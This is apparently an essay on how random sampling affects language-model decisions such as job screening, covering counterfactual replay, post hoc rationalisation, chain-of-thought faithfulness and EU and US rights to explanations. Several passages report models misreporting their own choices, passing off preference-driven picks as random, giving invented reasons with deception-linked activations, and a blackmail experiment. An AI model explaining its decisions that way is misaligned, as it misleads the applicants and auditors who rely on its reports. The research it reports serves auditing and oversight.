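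A limit on reasoning length can also create false turning points. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gave two small models 89 mathematics problems each, cut off their reasoning at various points, and then allowed about 1,000 more tokens. The success rate often rose suddenly because the remaining work had become short enough to fit within the limit, not because the model had made a breakthrough.

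Bulut therefore compared each partial solution with a fresh start that had the same total number of tokens. A partial solution counted as a breakthrough only if it beat the fresh start by at least 50 percentage points and a fresh start of 4,096 tokens also fell short. Only one of the 178 cases passed. The earlier reasoning was still useful, since continuing beat restarting in all nine of the long runs that allowed an exact comparison, by a median of 31 points. If an employer caps the length of its system's reasoning, an auditor should make the same comparison before attributing a jump to what a sentence said.

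### The same luck with a different fact

None of these reruns can show what the original run would have produced in different circumstances, because each uses new random numbers. Suppose another applicant to the one-word screening system also had chances of 0.5 for "interview", 0.3 for "hold" and 0.2 for "reject". The random number was 0.4, so the system answered "interview". The employer then discovers that the form overstated the applicant's experience. With the correct figure, the chances would have been 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A rival wants to know whether the applicant would still have got the interview.

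If the software lists the options in the order interview, hold, reject, then "interview" now covers 0 to 0.3 and "hold" covers 0.3 to 0.8, so the number 0.4 gives "hold". If the order is interview, reject, hold, then "reject" covers 0.3 to 0.5, and the same number gives "reject". Both versions would have given "interview" for the original form, and they give every applicant identical chances with either form. A distribution audit therefore could not distinguish them, even though they would have given this applicant different results with the changed form.

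Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) state in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* that two systems can have the same distribution of results after every possible change, yet imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. Changing something and running the system again is an *intervention*, and it produces a new case. A *counterfactual* describes what would have happened in the original case with the same random draws, so an auditor has to know how the system turned those draws into a result.

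The *Gumbel-max* rule, which Token-DiFR also relies on, gives a third answer. It adds random noise to each option's score and picks the option with the highest total. The noise has to follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell-like curve. The applicant's original scores were 1.61 for "interview", 1.10 for "hold" and 0.69 for "reject", and the correction swaps the first two. Suppose the noise was 1.0 for "interview", 0.3 for "hold" and −0.2 for "reject". "Interview" wins with 2.61 on the original form and still beats "hold" on the corrected one, by 2.10 to 1.91. If the noise for "interview" had been 0.5, it would have won originally with 2.11 but lost to "hold" after the correction, by 1.91 to 1.60.

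With a log of the noise, the auditor gets one definite answer. Without it, the auditor knows only that the noise made "interview" win, and has to consider all the noise that could have done so. de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, prove a formula for the chance that the same option k wins both times when its probability is pₖ on one form and qₖ on the other:

P(k wins both) = pₖqₖ / (pₖqₖ + Σ max(pᵢqₖ, qᵢpₖ))

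where the sum covers the other options. For "interview", this is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.25 + 0.10) = 0.30. Since "interview" had a probability of 0.5 to begin with, it survives the correction in 0.30 / 0.5 = 60 per cent of cases. A similar calculation gives 33 per cent for "hold" and 7 per cent for "reject".

The table compares the rules when the auditor knows that the first result was "interview" but has no record of the random numbers.

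| Rule | interview | hold | reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the order interview, hold, reject | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Line in the order interview, reject, hold | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Gumbel-max | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| Fresh draw on the corrected form | 30% | 50% | 20% |

So the rival's question has no answer until someone specifies the rule, even if everyone agrees on the probabilities.

### Holding the noise fixed through a whole text

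*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) extends the method from one word to a whole text. In one example, a model says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. To find out what it would have said after choosing purple, the researchers change that word and generate the rest using the noise from the original run. The new reply keeps the structure of the first one and mentions lavender, whereas an ordinary rerun with new noise might have changed the subject.

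Restarting with the same seed isn't enough, because the edited text may have a different number of tokens, and the random numbers would then go to the wrong positions. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every position, which takes little memory. But if the model itself adds a word to its reasoning, each later idea moves along by one position and gets different noise. Once two long chains of thought have drifted apart, the random numbers they share hardly ever apply to the same ideas.

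When nobody saved the noise, an auditor can also work backwards from the text to noise that would have produced it. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, do this to show students a better version of their essays. For each word the student wrote, a program draws noise high enough for that word to be chosen, and noise for the other words too low to beat it. It replays this noise with a prompt for a higher-scoring essay, so the new essay tends to stay close to the original. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies Gumbel-max to the question of what a software agent would have done if its user had given a different instruction.

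The recovered noise is invented, which matters a great deal in an audit, though not for an essay that no sampler wrote. The recovered numbers could have produced the decision, but so could many others. If the employer's software used a different rule, the replay simulates a system that never assessed the applicant.

### Is Gumbel-max the right rule to assume?

Chatzi and colleagues defend Gumbel-max on the grounds that it has *counterfactual stability*. If a change multiplies the original result's probability by at least as large a factor as another option's, the result can't switch to that option. Suppose A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4, and the system picks A. If a change raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the system must still pick A.

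The line method can violate this when there are three options. Suppose the order is hold, interview, reject, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and a draw of 0.45 gives "interview". A stronger application raises the chances of "hold" to 0.5 and "interview" to 0.2. "Hold" now covers everything up to 0.5, so the same draw gives "hold", and the applicant loses the interview even though their chance of getting one doubled. Gumbel-max rules out such reversals, though Chatzi and colleagues warn that trimming the options with top-k or top-p can remove the guarantee.

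Stability is a good reason to build a system with Gumbel-max, but it isn't evidence that an existing system used it. If the employer's software used the line method, the stronger application would have lost the interview, and an auditor has to report that. Ravfogel and colleagues say they chose Gumbel-max because it is simple and because similar models have long been used in research on human decisions, and they acknowledge that other natural choices exist.

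Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to carrying over the noise. Beckers argues that a language model is meant to be a random process, so we can't infer from the original result what a different prompt would have produced. Instead, we should run the new prompt, several times if necessary. The applicant's chances on the corrected form are then 30, 50 and 20 per cent, whatever the first form produced. This method needs no access to the sampler, so it works with closed commercial models.

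Beckers adds that stability can hinder attempts to explain a decision. People often explain a decision by finding a small change to the input that would have produced a different result, and a method that favours the original result makes such changes harder to find. For example, among applicants with the original chances who drew "reject", Gumbel-max would leave 83 per cent rejected after the correction, while a fresh draw would reject 20 per cent. The fresh draw would be better for learning what the system responds to.

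For a logged run, however, Beckers's approach leaves out something the auditor knows. The generator is a deterministic program, so the number 0.4 and the list order determine what the software would have returned. Beckers recognises this literal reading of the machinery but prefers to treat the sampling as ideal chance. That is sensible when the draw was not recorded, or when the question concerns the system in general. But the rival asked about one run, and the auditor can answer that question exactly from the log.

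### When the same word means something else

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a different problem with token-level methods, which always favour the token that actually appeared, whatever it means in the new situation. In their example, a language model playing a text adventure meets a bear and can face it (1), hide (2) or run away (3). It picks 2. We then want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 means facing the lion. Keeping the noise fixed makes "2" more likely again, so the model's cautious choice with the bear is treated as evidence that it would face the lion.

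Their alternative carries over the meaning of the original choice. The auditor first labels each option, for example as cautious or courageous. If the original choice was cautious, the method raises the chance of a cautious one in the jungle, then picks among the options that fit, in proportion to the model's own probabilities. It needs only samples from the model. In tests with a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments, it kept the meaning of the original more consistently than the token-level method.

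A screening system could have the same problem if it answers with a number and two versions of the form list the options in a different order. Labeling the options by meaning solves this, but the result then depends on which labels the auditor chooses. An auditor who groups "hold" with "interview" as "not rejected" may reach a different conclusion from one who groups it with "reject" as "no interview yet". And if the employer's software attaches its noise to the digit 2, the strange answer correctly describes what the software would have done. Labeling by meaning is more useful for describing an agent's tendencies than for reconstructing a particular run.

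### Sharing luck between similar prompts

The same mathematics can make a system more consistent. De Mijolla and colleagues use the same noise for several versions of a question, so that similar prompts tend to get similar answers. Suppose a screening prompt has three possible answers for an applicant, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under one wording and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 under another. The two wordings give the same answer 34 per cent of the time with separate draws, and about 77 per cent of the time with shared Gumbel noise. Sharing the noise doesn't change the probabilities under either wording, because the noise for any single answer still follows the right distribution.

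De Mijolla and colleagues tested this on 300 questions and a rephrased version of each. Because similar answers may use the same words in different places, they also developed a way to attach noise to words, with adjustments that keep each draw fair. Answers to the two versions became more alike at every temperature above zero. Matching that consistency by lowering the temperature would have required roughly halving it, which also changes what the model is likely to say.

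An employer should share noise only between versions of one person's application. If it used the same noise for everyone, all applicants with the same chances would get the same result, as they would if every run used a seed of 42. Sharing noise also makes the answers differ less often, which hides a fault from anyone who checks only whether they agree. If one wording gives a 30 per cent chance of an interview and the other gives 50 per cent, the wording matters as much with shared noise as without it.

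Shared noise makes it much easier for auditors to detect whether a name affects a decision. With shared noise and repeatable arithmetic, two applications with identical probabilities always get the same answer in the one-word system, so a single mismatch proves that the name changed the probabilities. If the draws are separate, a mismatch is weak evidence because chance alone could cause it. Even with shared noise, a small change in the probabilities usually won't change the answer, so a match doesn't rule out an effect, and auditors still need many pairs to measure its size.

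## Reasons given after the draw

Rerunning a system hundreds of times to explain one rejection is slow and expensive. The employer could instead ask the model why it rejected the applicant and get an answer in seconds. Suppose the answer is that the applicant had a gap in their employment. The gap is real, and a human recruiter might have given the same reason, but the auditor still has to work out whether the gap led to the rejection or is only a plausible justification for it.

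A reason given after the draw could be a true report of a cause. If the system rejects the same application much less often when a gap in it is filled, the gap did increase the applicant's risk of rejection. The reason could also be a lie, if whoever gives it knows that something else caused the decision. It could be a *post hoc rationalisation*, meaning that it was produced after the choice and did not cause it. People can rationalise sincerely. Finally, it could be a later assessment of the option. An employer might reread the file and say that rejection was reasonable because the job requires a driving licence and the applicant has none. That assessment can be correct whatever caused the decision, and it misleads only if the employer presents it as the cause.

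Shkolnikov cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who in 1963 distinguished a reason that merely makes an action look sensible from the reason for which someone acted. Only the second must be one of the action's causes. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, sets a similar standard for language models' explanations, which should be coherent, fit the facts and have a proper link to the actions they explain. The employment gap easily meets the first two conditions, the only ones a reader of the rejection letter can check.

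### People explaining choices they did not make

In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. As Wu recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choices by differences they thought they saw in the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

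In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Before asking for their reasons, the researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the one they had not chosen. People objected to only 13 per cent of the swaps. In the rest, they explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices did not differ significantly in features such as certainty, detail and emotion.

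Wu repeated the experiment with a task that AI companies use to train their models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better reply in each pair. For four of those pairs, the page where they gave their reasons showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as their selection. They missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. One participant had chosen a reply that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. The reply shown in its place described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

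Some of these people may have noticed and kept quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) swapped photographs on a computer screen and measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Their 41 participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time, but picked out 84 per cent afterwards. Pupils also widened on swaps that people had not reported at the time. Of the ten participants who never objected during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had made up reasons for whatever picture they saw.

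Those eight were playing along, not sincerely misremembering a choice. The experiment made swaps easier to notice, with eight swaps per person and five seconds to look at each picture. But nine of Wu's participants also described the trick in a questionnaire after objecting to none of the swaps, so the 91 per cent is better read as the share of swaps that passed without complaint. Either way, people can give a fluent and specific reason for a choice they never made, and an auditor can't tell from the wording whether they believe it.

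### Telling a model that it chose the other option

Wu also tried the trick on 15 language models. Each model picked the better reply in each of 200 pairs and explained why. Wu then told the model that it had preferred the other reply and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 per cent. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 had called one reply unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after Wu said the model had chosen it.

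Most of the models had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu had them answer with only a letter and no reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, even though the letter was still visible. But only four of the 15 models got significantly worse, and six remained almost perfect. Wu suggests that some models check the claim against their earlier wording, while others go back to the replies they had compared. An employer who stores only the word "reject" and asks for an explanation months later may be removing the text that keeps the explanation accurate.

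The wording of an auditor's question can also affect the model's answer. In another condition, Wu correctly stated which reply the model had preferred but said the other was much better and urged the model to reconsider. Half of the 13 models in that comparison gave way at least 91 per cent of the time. An auditor who hints that a rejection was wrong may therefore get a confession that is no more reliable than the original defence.

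### A choice that begins with the draw

These experiments involved a real choice that could be misreported, but Shkolnikov examined a case without one. Shkolnikov gave the two open models, Gemma and Qwen, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The state of a standard language model at any point depends only on its fixed parameters and the text so far. Because the text was identical in every run, the model couldn't have secretly chosen 8 in one run and 3 in another. Yet when Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

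When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that answer a probability of about 99.9 per cent. Shkolnikov then let the sampler pick a number and left it in the text. The models' later answers followed that pick in about 99 per cent of branches, and their explanations followed it too. In a further version, the prompt also gave a reason for choosing 8, that it is an even number, and the models repeated that reason. The models therefore gave explanations both when the text contained a reason and when the sampler had picked the number.

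The one-word screening system is in the same position. A run that ends in "reject" and a run that ends in "interview" are identical until the sampler picks the word, so the model can't afterwards be reporting an earlier inclination to reject that the other run lacked. It could correctly write that something in the application gave rejection a 20 per cent chance. If a system reasons before it answers, two runs can differ well before the decision, and one may already contain a commitment to reject. The same argument then applies to the token where the two texts first diverged.

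Some software routinely produces reasons to fit the draw. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) describes a simulation of many AI agents in which the program sampled each agent's action separately from the answer the model had written. Among 92,874 decisions by honest agents whose reasons other agents could see, the sampled action contradicted the written reason 27 per cent of the time. The program discarded those reasons. In 11 per cent of all these decisions it had the model write a new reason for the sampled action, and in 16 per cent it left the reason blank. The paper calls the new reasons post hoc justifications. Someone who saw only the finished record would find that every reason in it agreed with its action.

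A claim that a choice was random can also be a rationalisation. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick at random between two weekend activities for a group of friends, and gave them a tool that returned the exact time. Claude Opus 4.7 had earlier rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 out of 100 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run, it looked at the time, decided that an even number meant the first option, and picked the mountain. In another run, that rule would have selected the nightclub, so the model used a different rule and picked the mountain again.

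GPT-5.5 used the clock in every reply, but the correlation between how much it liked an activity and how often it picked that activity was still 0.53, where 0 would mean no link. The correlation fell to 0.14 when the tool returned heads or tails, which leaves less room for interpretation. The models mostly presented their picks as random. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. An auditor can prevent this kind of excuse by requiring the rule before the number arrives, as in a public lottery.

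### What a model can recover from its earlier states

A model sometimes bases its account of itself on more than the transcript. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually replied that it was an accident.

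Next, Lindsey identified the activation pattern for the concept of bread by comparing the model's activations when it was asked about bread with those for other words. Lindsey added this pattern to the activations from before the forced reply and asked again. The model then often replied that it had meant to say "bread" and invented an explanation of why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern only during the later question had no similar effect.

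That last result rules out the possibility that any reminder of bread would make the model agree. The model's answer depended on its state before the word appeared, so it must have some access to that state. This partial access helped the model judge whether the word fitted what came before, but didn't reveal that a researcher had planted the concept, so the model made up an explanation. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, but Lindsey stresses that failures of introspection remain the norm.

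Later work also finds that models may detect a disturbance without identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted concepts in two large open models and asked whether they detected anything. The models often detected something but named the wrong concept, and one of them, Qwen, answered "apple" in three quarters of its wrong guesses. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that evidence of a planted concept appears in a model's middle layers and weakens before the output, so a model's answer may understate what it detected.

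Even a model with perfect introspection could answer only part of the applicant's question. The activations before the draw determine that "interview" has a probability of 0.5 and "reject" 0.2, so a model with full access to them could report that it had favoured an interview. The random number comes from separate software and never enters those activations, so the model could at best infer something about the sampler by reading its own output. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), a model correctly judged that its temperature was high because it had just written a whimsical sentence, but any other reader could have made the same inference.

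### Reasons on the record

Under the *Chenery rule* in American administrative law, a court can uphold an agency's action only on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers exchange shares they had bought during its reorganisation for shares in the new company. The Commission relied on principles from earlier court cases, but the Supreme Court found that those cases didn't support the refusal. The Commission's lawyers offered other grounds, which the Court refused to consider. The Commission then reconsidered the matter and reached the same result for reasons of its own, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

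The rule doesn't bind private employers, but it is a sensible test for any record of decisions. Under it, an organisation has to commit to a reason while it can still change its mind, and can't search for the best excuse after a complaint. An explanation that the model writes after the applicant complains would fail the test. A chain of thought written before the answer could pass, if the employer had adopted it as the reason for the decision. The Commission's second attempt also shows that an employer who finds a good reason late can reopen the case and make a new decision on that basis, instead of attaching the reason to the old one.

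But a reason can be recorded in time and still not be the cause. In 2018, the US Commerce Department said it would add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that the Secretary had set out to add the question long before, and that officials had then looked for another department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court concluded that the official reason seemed contrived.

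A chain of thought can have the same defect. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that a model samples its reasoning before its answer, but this order doesn't show that the reasoning caused the answer. In the blackmail experiment, statements about survival came before the decision and had almost no effect on it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could read the models' final answers from their activations before any reasoning appeared. When they pushed those activations towards a wrong answer, the models sometimes invented facts that supported it.

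Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found rationalised answers without tampering with the model. They asked comparison questions in both directions, in separate conversations, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first in 198 of 200 runs, correctly reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered "no" to the second in 126 of 200 runs, arguing that "south of" means little for places so far apart, which looks reasonable unless it is read alongside the first argument.

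Across 4,834 such pairs, the share that met Arcuschin and colleagues' strict test for rationalisation ranged from 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. They acknowledge that each wording may instead lead the model to recall different facts. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the model's activations before the reasoning started. These models are now old, and the low rates for the best of them are encouraging. But the test can only find biases that push both questions towards the same answer, so a low rate doesn't show that the reasoning caused the rest of the answers.

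Written reasoning often influences the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each list had an item the models almost always included, here Albert Einstein. The researchers then planted a sentence in the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave that item out. Across 50 such questions, the share of lists that included it fell from over 99 per cent to between 7 and 44 per cent, depending on the model and the sentence.

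The researchers therefore knew why the item was missing when they asked the models to explain it. The models acknowledged the planted reason in 14 to 71 per cent of replies when it was fairly sensible, for example that propagandists had misused Einstein's name, but in only 1 to 18 per cent when it was a declared hatred of humans. Otherwise they gave an unrelated reason, such as a wish to cover a range of scientific fields. Hao and colleagues also found activation patterns associated with deception during these replies, so some of them may be closer to lying than to rationalising, though an applicant could not tell which from the explanation alone.

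An explanation doesn't deserve more trust because it is self-critical. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing and then had to explain their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations and mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114. It also had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence.

Requiring a reason in advance can also change the decision. In a housing experiment in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), asking models for their reasons before they answered changed between a fifth and more than a third of the choices studied. An employer who adds this requirement has a different system, with different chances for each applicant, and needs a new distribution audit.

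### In defence of rationalisation

The psychologist Fiery Cushman defends inventing reasons afterwards in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020). He argues that people often act from instinct, habit or social custom, which can contain useful information they have never put into words. For example, a recruiter might always telephone referees before an interview because a former boss did. When asked why, she says that it catches exaggerated CVs. That was never her reason, but it may well be why the habit works, and she can now apply the idea to other parts of her job.

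This is a good defence of rationalising a habit, but it depends on the action containing some information. A language model's probabilities do, since they reflect a vast amount of human writing, so it may be worth asking why a model nearly always gives a certain answer. But the number 0.85 contains no information about the applicant, so a reason invented to explain why one run ended in "reject" and another in "interview" has none to uncover.

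The philosopher Jesse Summers, in *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc* (2017), defends rationalisation on other grounds. Summers argues that people who rationalise are usually sincere, and that finding a reason helps them work out which reasons they are willing to accept. They can then try to live up to those reasons. An employer who tells one applicant that an employment gap was decisive gives the next applicant a standard to appeal to.

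That benefit becomes a danger when the first decision was a draw. Suppose an applicant has a one-in-five chance of rejection and is rejected, the model's explanation cites the employment gap, and the employer adds "reject applicants with employment gaps" to the prompt. A chance outcome then becomes the rule for every applicant with a gap. People are prone to something similar. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe studies in which people came to like an option more after an experimenter falsely presented it as their choice. The employer should therefore judge such a reason on its merits, as a proposal for future cases, and not give it extra weight just because a decision seemed to follow from it.

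### Asking for reasons for every option

An auditor can test a reason by asking for the reasons the applicant would have received if the draw had gone differently. The auditor reruns the application until each possible answer has come up, which takes about seven runs on average when the chances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After each answer, the auditor asks the system why it gave that answer, using the same neutral wording each time. Someone who knows the job criteria, but not which answer the applicant received, then checks all three explanations against the application.

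If the case for rejection is plainly weaker than the case for an interview, the decision is hard to defend, however well the letter reads. If all three cases are equally good, they may show that each option was acceptable, and the employer can then try to defend the draw as a choice among them. But they can't explain why the system selected "reject", because the employer would have had an equally good reason for either of the other options. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal expert saw this in pairs of opposite answers from the same model, finding no unsound analysis in either.

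Suppose the system gives a convincing reason for 95 per cent of its right decisions. If it also does so for 95 per cent of its wrong ones, a convincing reason is no evidence that this rejection was right. If it does so for only 19 per cent of its wrong ones, the reason favours the rejection by 5 to 1. The auditor can estimate these rates from cases where the right answer is clear.

The assessor needs to check the facts in each explanation and apply the criteria, because a persuasive explanation can still be wrong. Gemini's arguments about the river and the salt flat were both plausible, yet one of the answers had to be wrong. It is also safer to wait for the model to give each answer on its own than to insert "interview" into a transcript and ask the model to defend it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected 9 to 35 per cent of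 inserted answers that went against its preferences, and that models often returned to their usual view without mentioning the insertion.

If the assessor is a language model, the auditor should present all three answers as someone else's. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when the answer was presented as its own, but showed no such bias when the answer was attributed to another model.

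Comparing the explanations still doesn't show whether the employment gap affected the applicant's chances. A distribution audit with the gap filled in can test that. If the risk of rejection stays at 20 per cent, the model's reason was a rationalisation, even if a careful recruiter would have agreed with it.

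## What the person affected by a draw can demand

A rejected applicant can't rerun the application a thousand times with the employment gap filled in, because the employer holds the prompt, the settings and the log. What the applicant learns depends on what they can make the employer provide.

Suppose the system answers only yes or no, and would say yes to this applicant in 46 per cent of runs, about the average in the résumé study by Macar and colleagues. On the run that counts, it says no. The applicant might claim a right to any of these:

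- an honest draw, which nobody rigged or secretly repeated
- acceptable chances, given the criteria for the job
- reasons for the refusal
- the same treatment as another applicant whose case was the same

The employer replies, "You had a 54% chance of refusal and were refused." Even if true, this reply satisfies none of the four claims. An employer who rigged the draw could have written the same thing. The employer gives the chances without justifying them and says nothing about the applicant, and somebody with an identical application may have got an interview. The laws below mostly concern the claim to reasons.

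### What EU data protection law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human involvement as an example. An employer may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the applicant explicitly consents. Article 15 entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

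These rules may still apply to the employer even if a recruiter clicks "confirm". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

In February 2025, the Court explained what counts as meaningful information in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over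 a complex formula isn't enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*.

The employer's sentence almost certainly fails this test, because it doesn't explain how the system used the applicant's data. A better answer would be that the system considered experience and employment dates, that the gap lowered the chance of an interview from 70 to 46 per cent, and that a random draw then decided the outcome. No court has decided whether even that answer would be enough.

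The Court's suggestion about different data is also ambiguous when a system draws at random. Suppose the system answers "yes" when the number drawn is below 0.46, and would have done so below 0.70 without the gap. If the logged number is 0.60, the answer would have been "yes" without the gap. If it is 0.85, the applicant would have been refused either way, though the gap reduced their chances just as much. An applicant deciding whether to challenge the refusal needs to know both how the gap changed the odds and what the same draw would have produced without it.

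To check that the draw wasn't rigged, the applicant might ask for the random number. The GDPR gives people access to their personal data, and in the *Nowak* case (2017) the Court held that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A number that decided one person's application seems to fit that description, but no court has ruled on this. Even with the number, the applicant couldn't tell whether the employer had tried other seeds first.

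These rules may change, though the existing Article 22 applies until a new law passes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including changes to Article 22 that *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, describes as weakening it. EDRi found that an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped those changes. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations still had to wait until the European Parliament agreed its own position.

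### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR may miss, because it applies even when a person makes the final decision, as long as they base it on the output of a high-risk AI system. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including screening job applications. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, someone who considers that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand an explanation from the organisation using the system. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

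The employer's sentence would fail here too, because it leaves out whether a recruiter reviewed the answer and names no element of the decision. The draw looks like a main element, since the same application could have led to either result depending on the draw, but no authority has decided whether an employer must disclose it.

No authority has decided when people can start using Article 86 against an employer, either. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. That July, an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems like this one as high-risk, but it didn't mention Article 86. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that provisions that weren't postponed began to apply in August 2026. On that view, an applicant could rely on Article 86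 now, because Annex III already lists recruitment.

The case for the later date is stronger. The right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that settle this aren't yet in application. The amended Act also applies to operators of high-risk systems that were in service before the classification rules begin only if the design later changes significantly. Every system in use today is in that position. Read literally, this would also let an employer who installed a screening system in November 2027 and never substantially changed it avoid Article 86 afterwards. (Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

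Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit Article 86's effect. If a computer rejects an applicant without human involvement, the GDPR is the safer basis for a demand.

### Refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled rejected borrowers in the United States to specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons, and expressly makes it insufficient to say that the borrower failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires a lender using a scoring system to give the factors it actually scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious. These rules cover loans, not job applications.

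Telling a borrower "You had a 54% chance of refusal" would not satisfy Regulation B, because it is no more specific than reporting a failing score. It is harder to say what the lender should write instead. Suppose two borrowers have identical files, including a short credit history, and the system approves one and refuses the other. The lender tells the second borrower that the short history was the reason. That may be true in the sense that a longer history would have raised the chance of approval to 80%, but the first borrower had the same history and got the loan.

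The rule may require the lender to list the draw as a principal reason, because the draw made the difference between the two borrowers. On a narrower reading, the rule covers only facts about borrowers, which they can correct or improve, so it would exclude a random number. No court or regulator has settled this. A notice that gives only the credit history would mislead the borrower into thinking that the lender refuses people with short histories. An accurate notice would also say how the history affected the borrower's chance of approval and that a draw decided the outcome.

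### Judges who toss coins

Many courts assign cases to judges by lot, but a judge who decides a case by tossing a coin risks losing the job. Adam Samaha's *Randomization in Adjudication* (2009) examines this contrast. In 1982 a New York judge, Alan Friess, let a coin toss decide whether a pickpocket would serve 20 or 30 days in jail, and the state's judicial conduct commission ruled that he should be removed. A Virginia judge who used a coin in a custody case also lost his post, though he had committed other misconduct, including making a woman lower her trousers in court.

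When judges differ, a randomly assigned case is decided only partly on its merits. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, reports that Colombians seeking asylum at Miami's immigration court had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and 88 per cent with another. If a fair draw sent a typical case to one of those two, the applicant's chance before the draw would be 46.5 per cent.

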